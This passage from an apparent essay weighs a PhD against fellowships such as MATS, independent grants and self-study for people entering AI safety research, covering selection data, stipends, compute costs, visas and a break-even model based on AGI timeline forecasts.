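In a small group, even random numbers will partly match the ratings by chance, and the last column shows how much. It assumes five features in the seventh round and nine in the others. In the seventh round, the applications matched the ratings no better than random numbers would have. The accompanying text puts the share below 25% in every round, which contradicts two of the three results.

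No single feature, including education, was a strong predictor in all three rounds. For example, in random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher programming test score 70% to 78% of the time, but among people who got in, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Someone preparing alone should probably practise enough to pass tests like this and then go back to research.

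Education may matter more than these ratings suggest, because they cover only people whom MATS admitted. Someone who got in without a degree probably had an unusually good project or reference to make up for it, so degrees look less useful among fellows than they would among all applicants in those rounds. The ratings are also rough, because mentors who gave a fellow a high mark for one quality tended to give high marks for everything.

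### What fellowship results can show

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni what they had gained from the programme, and 123 replied. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The last three mainly help people get hired, and together they had 75 mentions, so alumni seem to value a fellowship at least as much for helping them get work as for what it teaches them.

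People whose careers are going well tend to be more likely to answer surveys like this. MATS had about 446 alumni a few months later, so probably fewer than a third of them answered. Even if all 123 respondents had jobs in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. The survey's figures on employers also look wrong. They show every respondent from one recent group working at a leading AI company, and 94% of the same group working at an AI safety organisation.

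Publication records are a little better as evidence because they don't depend on who answers a survey. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 fellows from a group that finished about two years earlier had published something since, compared with 12 of 87 from the most recent group, who had had about six months. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare a PhD student who publishes nothing in the first year with a fellow who had two years.

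Even perfect records of what MATS fellows did next could not show how much the fellowship helped, because many of the fellows would have found work in AI safety anyway. MATS accepts fewer than 6% of applicants and chooses them partly for their research record and their interest in the field.

MATS could find out more by following the 63 people whom mentors ranked for summer 2026 but who did not initially get an offer. According to the analysis, fine distinctions between the best applicants are largely guesswork, so people just above and just below the cut-off are probably very similar. If 75% of those who got in were working in AI safety two years later, compared with 60% of those who narrowly missed out, most of the difference would probably be due to the fellowship. Some of the 63 will get a place later or join another programme, so the comparison would show the value of an offer from MATS,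 which is less than the value of doing a fellowship rather than none.

Universities could do the same with people who narrowly miss a PhD place. Without such comparisons, the 75% figure for MATS and the large share of PhDs at Anthropic are poor guides to what either route would do for a particular person.

### Getting a first reference

Of the 189 fellowship applicants who did well enough for mentors to rank them in summer 2026, 140 (about three-quarters) had no referee at an AI safety organisation. A referee in the field still helps, and newcomers can easily get stuck if they need a fellowship to get one.

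A self-taught person leaving an unrelated job may have only a manager to ask for a reference, and applicants with referees from other industries did worse than average. It would be better to find at least one referee who has seen their research. They could send a replication to the people who wrote the original paper, or fix problems in an open-source tool that safety researchers use. Someone who has reviewed their code for two months can describe how they work, even if the two have never met. The AI Security Institute also counts strong open-source contributions in an engineer's favour.

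PhD students can ask their adviser for a reference, but an employer in AI safety may not know that adviser. Spending a summer on a safety team or writing a paper with a safety researcher would give them a second referee whose judgement the employer can assess. This is also useful for students whose thesis isn't about AI safety.

A recommendation letter is much more useful when the referee is specific. Employers told MATS they would like mentors to assess fellows on research taste, speed, communication and independence. For example, a referee might write that the student noticed a flaw in the adviser's own experiment and redesigned it in a week, which is more informative than calling the student brilliant.

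Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them consider four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. A trial would suit people with good skills and few contacts, although someone with a full-time job or children might not be able to do one.

It is usually worth applying to MATS again after a rejection. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Most of this gap came from the early stages, and it was much smaller among applicants who reached the mentors. Some returning applicants had probably improved, while others may have been stronger to begin with, since people who did very badly the first time are less likely to reapply.

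Applying for a fellowship doesn't have to delay a PhD. For the winter 2027 round, MATS closed applications in early September and sent offers in November, shortly before most American PhD applications are due. The fellowship ends on 10 April, and American universities commonly want an answer to their offers by mid-April. If the dates are similar in another year, a person could apply for both, spend the winter doing research with a mentor, and then decide whether they still want the PhD.

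## Money, equipment and freedom to choose a topic

### What a PhD pays

Strong American universities now pay PhD students a modest but livable income. Stanford's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions* gives a minimum of $58,460 for 2026–27 for students on a half-time assistantship, and $58,500 for those on the university's own fellowships. A half-time assistantship means working 20 hours a week, according to Stanford's *2026-27 Minimum Assistantship Salary Table* (2026), although research assistants can often spend much of that time on their own thesis. MIT pays doctoral students on fellowships $52,764, or up to $60,678. It also covers the $5,148 annual cost of health insurance for students with full-year research appointments.

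British stipends are much lower. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, raised its minimum stipend to £21,805 from October 2026, or £23,805 in London (*UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The minimum is roughly half of Stanford's stipend, though British students usually pay no income tax on theirs and finish a year or two sooner. In 2025 UKRI also began allowing up to 28 weeks of medical leave, which someone living on a six-month grant is unlikely to get.

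A few fellowships are specifically for doctoral students in AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes one that pays tuition for five years, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 and has given no date for reopening. Fellows who join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing must donate half of their pay, including stock. Students who hope to work on a company's safety team therefore have reason to think hard before accepting.

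The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It chose 14 fellows from 240 applications (about 6%), according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All fellows get budgets for computing and conferences, but only those ranked in the top 1% of applicants get living expenses, of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. Current and prospective PhD students can apply for the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* until 20 December 2026. With so few awards, most students who want to work on safety will depend on the usual funding from a department or an adviser.

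### Grants for independent work

People who study or do research on their own have to raise money in smaller amounts. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000 and support people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded 84 of them, averaging about $63,000, and usually decides in about two weeks. It generally won't pay for a PhD. It also offers grants of up to $20,000 for shorter projects. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 of these, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each on average. That might pay for the computing in a replication but not for a year of study.

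Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports both routes. The examples of independent study in its *Career development and transition funding* last three to six months, and it aims to decide on applications within six weeks. It will also consider PhD students whose existing funding requires them to teach or restricts their research. Cecil Abungu, who studies law and AI at Cambridge, said that without Coefficient Giving's grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD.

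A newcomer's chance of getting a grant is hard to estimate. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small-grants programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%, but not all of these were for AI safety. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 37.4% at the Long-Term Future Fund between January 2022 and April 2023. That fund was for years an important source of small grants to individuals in AI safety, but it closed in 2026.

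*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now run large programmes, including some for career transitions. One new platform, Lightcone Commons, is open to individuals. It expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. EA Funds has also started a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, and its grants will usually be under $150,000.

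This is probably an improvement on late 2024, when *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* said that money for independent research had become significantly harder to get. But much of the new money may not go to learners, such as someone who wants six months to study neural networks. EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of ways to develop people but too few new organisations, so it is especially keen to support people who are starting one.

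### A budget over five years

For many technical graduates, the main financial cost of a PhD is the salary they give up. Suppose a graduate could earn $150,000 a year as a software engineer near Stanford. The table compares five ways of spending five years. It assumes that there are no pay rises or inflation, tax takes 12% of stipends and grants and 32% of salaries, living costs are $45,000 a year, and a grant of BlueDot's average size lasts a year. Apart from Stanford's stipend and the size of the grant, the inputs are rough assumptions.

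| Five-year plan | Income before tax | Income after tax | Left after living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD at Stanford | $292,000 | $257,000 | $32,000 |
| Software engineering throughout | $750,000 | $510,000 | $285,000 |
| One year of self-study on a grant, then engineering | $663,000 | $463,000 | $238,000 |
| One year of self-study on savings, then engineering | $600,000 | $408,000 | $183,000 |
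| Independent research, with grants for nine months of each year | $236,000 | $208,000 | −$17,000 |

The PhD student finishes about $253,000 behind the engineer, enough to pay for four average-sized BlueDot grants. If the student would have donated that money, the question is whether their PhD is likely to do more good than four other people's career changes. If they would have spent it on a house, they can treat the loss as a personal sacrifice.

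A year of self-study costs much less than a PhD, provided it leads to a job. Every six months spent looking for work costs another $51,000 after tax, but someone who lived on savings while studying could search for about a year and a half before being financially worse off than the PhD student.

Independent research looks worst financially over five years, even with funding for three-quarters of that time. The researcher would also have to buy their own health insurance, which the table leaves out. So someone who wants to do research for five years and has no job offer will usually be better off as a PhD student. The student can also earn more during the PhD. At the stipend mentioned earlier, a four-month fellowship at Anthropic pays more than Stanford's minimum for a whole year.

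### Computing power and access to models

How feasible a research project is outside a company depends largely on whether it requires looking inside a model or retraining it, or only asking it questions. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect or change it. But companies keep the weights of many of their best models private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send the model questions and receive answers.

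| Type of research | What it needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Time and good critics | Anyone |
| Testing how models behave, or trying to make them misbehave | API access, often for hundreds or thousands of dollars | Students and independent researchers |
| Interpretability and small training experiments | An open-weight model and a few rented processors | Students and independent researchers with a modest budget |
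| Checking whether a training method works on very large models | A large computing budget | AI companies and a few well-funded organisations |
| Studying unreleased models, or how a company trains and monitors its own | Internal access | Employees and a few invited outsiders |

Small experiments are cheap. Suppose it costs $2.50 an hour to rent a GPU, the type of chip people use to train neural networks. Retraining an open-weight model with seven billion parameters on a narrow task might take one GPU eight hours, or $20. A hundred such runs would cost $2,000, so someone working at home can afford serious research on small models.

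Fellowships provide far more than this. MATS gave fellows in its autumn 2026 programme $8,000 a month for computing, enough to keep about four of these GPUs running day and night. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month, according to *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026). At the MATS rate, a doctoral student would spend the Future of Life Institute's $10,000 in less than six weeks. Some university groups have good equipment of their own, but the student who quit a PhD in Germany often dropped ideas because there didn't seem to be enough computing power to test them.

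The same former student thinks academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with a bigger budget has to like it enough to try it on a large one. This is a disadvantage for research on training methods, but it matters less for interpretability, benchmarks and attempts to break a model's safeguards, where a result on a small or public model can be useful in itself.

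Even a company's own fellowship may not include access to its internal systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that the six-month OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which began in September 2026, gives outside researchers a stipend and access to the company's models. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* says fellows can't use OpenAI's internal systems. A fellow could test whether a released model hides its mistakes from users, but would probably need a job at OpenAI to find out how often the company's monitoring misses them.

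### Laboratory work on biological risk

Research on biological risk often can't be done at home. Someone who wants to test a new vaccine or antiviral drug needs a laboratory with containment equipment and an institution whose safety committee will approve the work. Many suppliers of biological materials sell only to institutions they have checked. Working with dangerous organisms without these safeguards could cause the kind of harm the person wants to prevent, and would often be illegal.

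Laboratory techniques are also difficult to learn from a description. A beginner may not realise that their cell cultures are contaminated, and so spend weeks collecting meaningless results, while a colleague at the next bench might notice in a minute. People therefore usually learn these techniques during a PhD or in a job as a technician or research assistant.

A person working alone could still do plenty of useful desk research. They could analyse public genetic data for early signs of an outbreak, compare the costs of masks and air filtration, or study how governments regulate risky experiments. They could also help with software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. Coefficient Giving offers the example of someone with a PhD in computational biology who spends four months learning about this kind of screening.

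Bryce Cai got a grant from Coefficient Giving to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. He changed his plans when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he built tests of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, and the internship led to a full-time job. Cai had already studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a company that made computational biology tools easier to use. Someone without that background would need much longer, even if they never had to enter a laboratory.

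### Who decides what to work on

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* claims that a PhD offers about as much freedom as independent research and is much more stable. This is plausible for a student with a relaxed adviser and flexible funding, but much less so for one whose professor hired them to carry out a particular project and promised the results to a funder. Even students who can nominally choose their own topic will probably drop an idea their supervisor hates.

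The source of a student's money may matter as much as choosing a flexible programme, which Critch advises. University of Oregon's *National Science Foundation* describes a government fellowship that gives students more time for research because they don't have to work for their stipend. Before accepting an offer, applicants without a fellowship should ask the adviser which grant would pay them, what the adviser has promised to do with it, and when it runs out.

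Independent researchers can choose any topic they can afford to work on, which for most means any topic a funder will pay for. BlueDot asks its grantees for weekly updates on what they have produced and learned, and discusses with them whether to continue, change or narrow their plans. Some PhD students get less supervision. But BlueDot expects plans to change, so its grantees may be able to abandon a bad idea more easily than a student whose thesis depends on it.

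The bigger problem is having to keep finding money. Suppose a researcher needs a new grant every six months, and each renewal has an 80% chance of success. Five years without a gap would take nine successful renewals, and the chance of that is only 13%. With one-year grants, it would take four, and the chance rises to 41%. EA Funds recognises that people who can't get money in time may choose a safer option such as a PhD. An independent researcher may also choose projects that will show results before the next application, even if a slower project would be better.

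Safety funders want a convincing explanation of how a project could reduce catastrophic risk, while thesis committees mainly want something new. A careful replication of a well-known safety experiment might therefore get a grant but make a weak thesis. Safety funders might reject a difficult theorem with no obvious use, even if it would make a strong thesis.

### Publication pressure and academic research

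Academics need publications to win grants and get jobs, and reviewers tend to prefer new methods with impressive results. Suppose a student can choose between two six-month projects. Improving the score on a popular benchmark has a 60% chance of producing a conference paper, while checking whether a company's safety test still works on other models has a 25% chance. Over five years, ten projects of the first kind would produce about six papers, and ten of the second kind would produce two or three. A student who needs three papers for a thesis has a strong reason to choose the benchmark, even if they think the safety test matters more.

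The student who quit the German PhD thinks this pressure makes a lot of research useless. They have seen academics judge a project idea first by whether it would make a popular paper, and only later, if at all, by whether it would help. They think most papers change nothing outside academia because they solve a problem nobody has, or because the people who should act on them never see them or ignore them. They accept that impact outside academia is a poor test of fundamental research, which is supposed to provide ideas that others can build on later.

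That is a big concession, since much of the safety research that suits a university is fundamental. A mathematical account of when an AI system would resist being switched off might have no use for ten years. But people can use the concession to justify almost any project. A student who calls their work fundamental should be able to explain what later result would depend on it and who might want that result.

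There don't seem to be good figures on how often AI companies adopt academic safety research. Citations don't measure this well, because a company can use a paper's method without citing it, or cite a paper without using it. Some useful research has certainly come from universities. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train language models on people's preferences, came out of Stanford in 2023, and Meta used it in training its Llama 3 models. Alexandra Souly, who had retrained with a Coefficient Giving grant, helped write StrongREJECT during an internship at Berkeley. Coefficient Giving describes it as a widely used test of whether people can get round a model's safeguards. So the former student could be right about most papers but wrong about the value of the best ones.

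Researchers outside universities face similar pressure. The Berkeley doctoral student who defended PhDs thinks funders also want publications from independent researchers, and that companies may want impressive products. The student advises deciding what to work on first, then finding a place that rewards it. Work that falls between fields, or that explains existing research instead of adding to it, may be better suited to a grant than a PhD.

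### Funding cuts in the United States

New PhD students may have less freedom than those who started a few years ago, because their professors have less money. Stanford (2026) reports that the cost of a research assistant on an external grant rose by about 45% between 2016 and 2026, and that grants to individual researchers haven't kept up with inflation. A grant that paid for ten years of a student's time in 2016 would pay for about seven now. Stanford is covering more of its students' tuition to reduce the cost to professors. MIT's *AY2027 Stipend Levels* mentions a higher federal tax on the university's endowment and a significant cut in federal research money.

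These pressures probably explain part of the drop of almost 10% in new doctoral students between 2024 and 2025. They can also affect students who do get a place, because a professor who has lost one of two grants may have to put every student on the remaining grant's topic.

Government fellowships would protect students from this, but their number has become very unpredictable. The US National Science Foundation cut its graduate fellowships from 2,300 to 1,500 in 2025. Grant Witness (2026) found that the agency had committed 2.3 times as much money per fellowship as in previous years, because it set aside all three years of funding at once. It could therefore use up the programme's budget on far fewer students.

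In 2026 the number of NSF Graduate Research Fellowships rose to a record 2,599, with AI research among the main beneficiaries, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. The number will probably fall again. Zhang (2026) reports in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* that the agency plans 1,500 awards for 2027. NSF had nearly 14,000 applicants when it announced 2,500 awards in 2026, so about 18% succeeded. If as many people apply for 1,500 awards, the success rate will fall to about 11%. The fellowship provides a $37,000 stipend for three years and $16,000 a year towards the cost of education, according to NSF's official call.

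### Why a visa can decide the matter

Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold these fellowships, so most foreign students depend on a department or an adviser. Even so, a foreign applicant may have a much stronger reason than an American to do a PhD, because a university can sponsor a student visa. A funder that makes a grant to an individual usually can't sponsor a visa, because it isn't the person's employer. Under BlueDot's agreement, for example, its grants don't create an employment relationship. An American could take such a grant and move to Berkeley to be near other safety researchers, but most foreigners would have to stay at home.

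A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* called higher education one of the easiest ways for a junior researcher to get long-term permission to work in the United States. Under 2025 rules, foreign graduates in science and engineering could usually work there for up to three years after their degree before needing a work visa.

Being in the United States became even more valuable that September, when a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. The immigration service later said the fee didn't apply to people already in the country who changed from a student visa. A small non-profit might therefore have been able to hire a new graduate of an American university but not an equally good researcher abroad. The proclamation was due to expire after a year unless the president extended it, so applicants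 need to check the current rules.

Some people may not be able to do a PhD in the United States. A June 2025 proclamation suspended new student visas for most citizens of 19 countries, and the government later added more countries.

Britain may suit some of these applicants better. People who finish a PhD there can apply to stay for three years, while from January 2027 most other graduates will get only 18 months. Three and a half years on a doctorate in Britain and another year and a half of work there would also add up to the five years of residence that the AI Security Institute's security clearance normally requires.

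People who stay in their own country can still study alone, but where they live affects who can pay them. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, whereas Coefficient Giving accepts applications from anywhere. A foreign applicant with a Coefficient Giving grant and a mentor who will meet them online may not need to move at first. If they want to work in a laboratory, or at a company that won't hire remotely, a funded PhD place may be their only realistic way to get there.

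## The cost of years in training when AI may advance quickly

A funded PhD place is worth much less if the research comes too late to matter. Someone who applies to American universities in December 2026 will start in autumn 2027 and, at the median pace for computer science, finish in spring 2033. Many people in AI safety expect AI to do most AI research well before then. If they are right, people may make the most important decisions about how to build and control AI before this student graduates.

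Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, thinks PhD students risk throwing away years of their lives because AI will have moved on so far by the time they graduate (*Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, Fore, 2026). *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is more cautious. It notes that a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and suggests that people who mainly want skills or credibility consider direct work instead.

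Gleave, who defends the PhD, accepts that there may not be time for it. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he estimates that becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. This looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within five years. With ten years left, a person could train for five and lead research for another five. But because Gleave's estimate is for reaching the role rather than completing the degree, someone who tries to become a lead through jobs or independent research will probably need about as long.

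A commenter on Gleave's post pointed out that people confuse "AI will arrive in about ten years" with "AI will probably arrive within ten years." In the second case it could arrive next year, so it may be better to start research as soon as possible. Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, they may do more good in half the time.

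### Lawsen's argument

In 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that the choice of whether to do a PhD shouldn't depend much on when people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He used a forecast of AGI's arrival from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The median date was July 2027, but the forecast gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive that year. It gave a 25% chance of AGI before August 2024 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

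Lawsen considered a delay of six years, which would have lasted until January 2029. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after that date, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If it had not already arrived, the chance that the delay would end before AGI was 41/91, or 45%. So if work after AGI is useless, which Lawsen thought very unlikely, a career that starts six years late keeps 45% of its value, and the delay is worth it if it makes the later work at least 2.2 times as good.

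This calculation probably makes the delay look worse than it is, because it gives a career the same value whether AGI comes two years after the delay or 20. If every year of work counts, the person loses the largest share of their career when AGI comes early and they had little time anyway, and keeps most of it when AGI comes late. On the same forecast, they would probably keep more than half of their career's value.

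Lawsen didn't want people to take the forecast literally. He thought nobody could predict AGI reliably, so people should spread their probability over a wider range of dates. A wider range makes planning for a single year even less sensible, although it can also mean taking very early dates more seriously.

He also argued that a PhD is more like an entry-level research job than simply a delay. He cited Alex Turner's thesis on AI alignment and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a PhD. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it means taking a different path rather than reaching the same job six years sooner.

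Lawsen's main conclusion was that personal fit matters more than timelines. How well a person suits a particular PhD can easily change its value by more than a factor of two. An unhappy student with an absent supervisor might learn less than they would have in a job, however late AGI arrives.

One reader agreed with much of this but thought Lawsen hadn't shown that timelines matter little. The reader argued that because forecast timelines had shortened, fewer people should probably do PhDs than before, and those who do should be a better fit. Lawsen replied that the two of them probably disagreed about how much the ideal number of PhD students had changed, and that planning such numbers for a whole community is usually a bad way to decide who should do what.

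### A break-even model

A simple model shows how high the bar should be. It assumes that a person's work counts only until a certain date, and that the chance of the date arriving is the same every year until it does. If the median date is *M* years away, the chance that a PhD of *d* years ends in time is

*p* = 2^(−*d*/*M*).

For a five-year PhD and a median of four years, this is 42%.

Suppose that a year of the person's best alternative is worth 1, a year of the PhD is worth *r*, and a year of work after the PhD is worth *q*. Because the yearly chance never changes, a student who finishes in time can expect as many useful years ahead as they could on their first day. On average, a share *p* of their useful years therefore comes after the PhD and 1 − *p* during it. The two routes are equally good when *r*(1 − *p*) + *qp* = 1, which gives

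*q* = (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

The table shows how many times as good the later work must be for a five-year PhD to break even.

| Median date (*M*) | Chance of finishing in time | *q* if *r* = 0 | *q* if *r* = 0.5 | *q* if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 years | 42% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 years | 65% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 14 years | 78% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

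A person who expects a PhD to make their later work 1.5 times as good, and whose thesis is worth half as much as the work they would otherwise do, should enrol if the median forecast is 14 years but not if it is four. This supports Lawsen's critic. But if the thesis is worth 80% as much, they should enrol in both cases, and how well the PhD suits them matters more than the forecast.

Nobody has measured *q*. A good mentor could raise it by helping a student develop research taste sooner, and the commenter on Gleave's post thought a factor of three was plausible. At *q* = 3, a five-year PhD breaks even with a median of 3.2 years even if the thesis is worthless. The study of German mathematicians suggests a smaller effect. A department one standard deviation above average raised students' lifetime citations by a little over half, but this compares a better PhD with an average one.

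In this model, treating the median arrival date as certain also exaggerates how much training must improve later work to be worthwhile. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, five years of training with no useful output would have to make later work twice as good. With the same median but a constant yearly chance of arrival, later work would have to be only 1.4 times as good, because AI may arrive much more than ten years from now. So the possibility that AI will arrive next year is not enough on its own to justify skipping training.

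### Why the thesis topic matters so much

The formula for *q* can also be written as 1 + (1 − *r*)(1/*p* − 1). If *r* is 1, *q* is 1 whatever the timelines, because the student is already doing as much good as they would elsewhere. A student who writes a thesis on compressing images and plans to move into AI safety afterwards has an *r* close to 0. With a median of four years, their later work would need to be 2.4 times as good. A student who tests whether language models hide their real reasoning might have an *r* of 0.6, and their later work would need to be only 1.6 times as good.

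The timing of the useful work also matters. Suppose three of the five years are worth as much as the alternative and the other two are worth nothing. With a median of four years, *r* is 0.70 if the useful years come first but only 0.49 if they come last, because later years are more likely to fall after the date. American programmes usually begin with courses, and Critch advises students to spend their early projects learning. Both may still be sensible, but delaying useful work loses more value if timelines are short. A student could reduce this loss by turning a course project into a small safety paper.

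*r* also depends on the alternative. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mentions that a safety organisation would usually have hired someone else who cares about safety, while a PhD place might have gone to someone who doesn't. If the next candidate for a job is nearly as good, taking the job adds little, and *r* could be above 1. This argument is easy to exaggerate, because the rejected candidate may do other useful safety work if they can find another position. Still, a junior job with hundreds of strong applicants is a weaker alternative than it looks.

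On the other hand, *r* may be lowest when timelines are shortest. Lawsen noted that if AGI arrives early, something like current methods will probably have been enough, and academics find it harder than companies do to work on the most advanced models. A student should therefore ask how useful their thesis would be if AI advanced very quickly, not only how useful it would be on average.

Isola, who runs a research group at MIT, is more optimistic about academic work in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). He tells students they may have more influence working in public than in secret at a company. When students worry that an AI will do their work better next year, he replies that their work may be needed to get to next year. This is a reasonable answer for a student whose results others can use immediately, but not for one who spends four years building something nobody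 can use until it is finished.

### What the model leaves out

Self-study takes time too. With a median of four years and no useful thesis work, the required *q* falls from 2.4 to 2.0 if the alternative to a PhD is a year of unproductive study followed by a job. A three-and-a-half-year British doctorate would also lower the required *q*, to 1.8, although a student who first needs a master's degree would lose some of this advantage.

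People also get better at research outside a PhD. If a research engineer's work would be 1.5 times as good after five years in a job, then with a median of four years, a PhD graduate's work would need to be 2.9 times as good as the engineer's is now. Comparing a new PhD graduate with an engineer in their first month would credit the PhD with improvement that would have happened anyway.

Early work may count for more than later work. A small improvement to a company's monitoring in 2027 might shape how it trains every later model, while a better method in 2032 might arrive after everyone has settled on another. But newcomers may have little influence over the next two years whatever they do. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timelines. A senior government official can do a lot right away, whereas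 a new graduate may have much more influence after some years of training. If each focuses on the period when they can do the most, the graduate should give more weight to longer timelines than the official does.

Careers in the model also never end, but this makes little difference. With a median of 14 years and no useful thesis work, ending every career after 40 years raises *q* only from 1.28 to 1.34.

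A more serious problem is choosing the date after which safety work stops being useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the point at which AI takes over AI research from the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Safety research could still be useful between the two, so the first point is not necessarily the right cutoff. The gap could be very short, however. Suppose the median forecast for automated AI research is two years away, and human work stays useful for two years after it is automated. Those two extra years raise the chance of finishing a five-year PhD in time from 18% to 35%.

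### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time is left. In May 2026, Todd reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. That date was about two years and eight months away, so the median time to automation would be about two years if the chance were the same each year. Todd thought many people at the leading companies shared Clark's view. Forecasters with good records had also told him there was about a 10% chance that automation would begin in 2026.

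Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Patel doesn't call 2030 a median, but treating it as one gives an *M* of up to four years.

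In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research, and the improved systems speed it up further, leading to rapid progress. Erdil doubts that better software could sustain this for long without more computing power and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks an explosion before 2029 is more likely than not.

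Some forecasts are even shorter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the best humans. Paul Christiano, head of the safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026). Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

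The table converts these forecasts into the terms of the model. They concern different events, so the differences between them are not all disagreements.

| Forecaster | Event | Implied *M* | Chance that it comes after a five-year PhD | *q* if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces a company's human researchers | About 1 year | 3% | 16.5 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1.7 years | 13% | 4.3 |
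| Clark | Automated AI research | 2 years | 18% | 3.3 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | Up to 4 years | 42% | 1.7 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 14 years | 78% | 1.1 |

If Erdil's forecast is right, an ordinary good PhD with some useful thesis work is easily worth the time. If Clark's is right, a PhD is worth it only if it is exceptional or the thesis is nearly as useful as what the student would otherwise do. If the AI Futures Project is right, almost no training that takes years is worthwhile, and even a year of self-study would have only a 50% chance of ending in time.

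Relying on any one of these forecasts would be unwise. The AI Futures Project's predictions have been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the project's best-known scenario had predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. Then progress sped up. Three months after the previous forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

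The change in November was even larger. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large was less than 4% in even the project's most aggressive forecast. This is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but also to expect more revisions before a student who starts in 2027 finishes first-year courses.

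Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case nothing does. Someone who leaves a good safety job for a PhD on an unrelated topic could be making the first mistake, and someone who spends all their savings on six months of study, with no plan for 2028, is making the second.

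Applying for a PhD doesn't commit anyone to starting one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* estimates that applying takes at least a few days of full-time work, or up to a few weeks for someone who applies carefully to many places, with fees of around $80 per application. Someone who gets an offer can keep their other plans going and see how AI develops before the autumn. By September 2027, they will know whether the most extreme forecasts for that year are coming true. Applicants who are unsure about starting should tell a prospective adviser, who may be counting on them.

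### Skills that may keep their value

Training that finishes in time can still lose its value if AI learns the same skills. *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026) describes giving an AI agent a research idea and getting back a finished paper. The paper is usually solid but boring, with good statistics and terrible writing, roughly what used to be a respectable first paper for a PhD student. Patel reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

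People should be wary of spending years learning to carry out experiments someone else has designed. The employers MATS interviewed already expect to need fewer people for this work.

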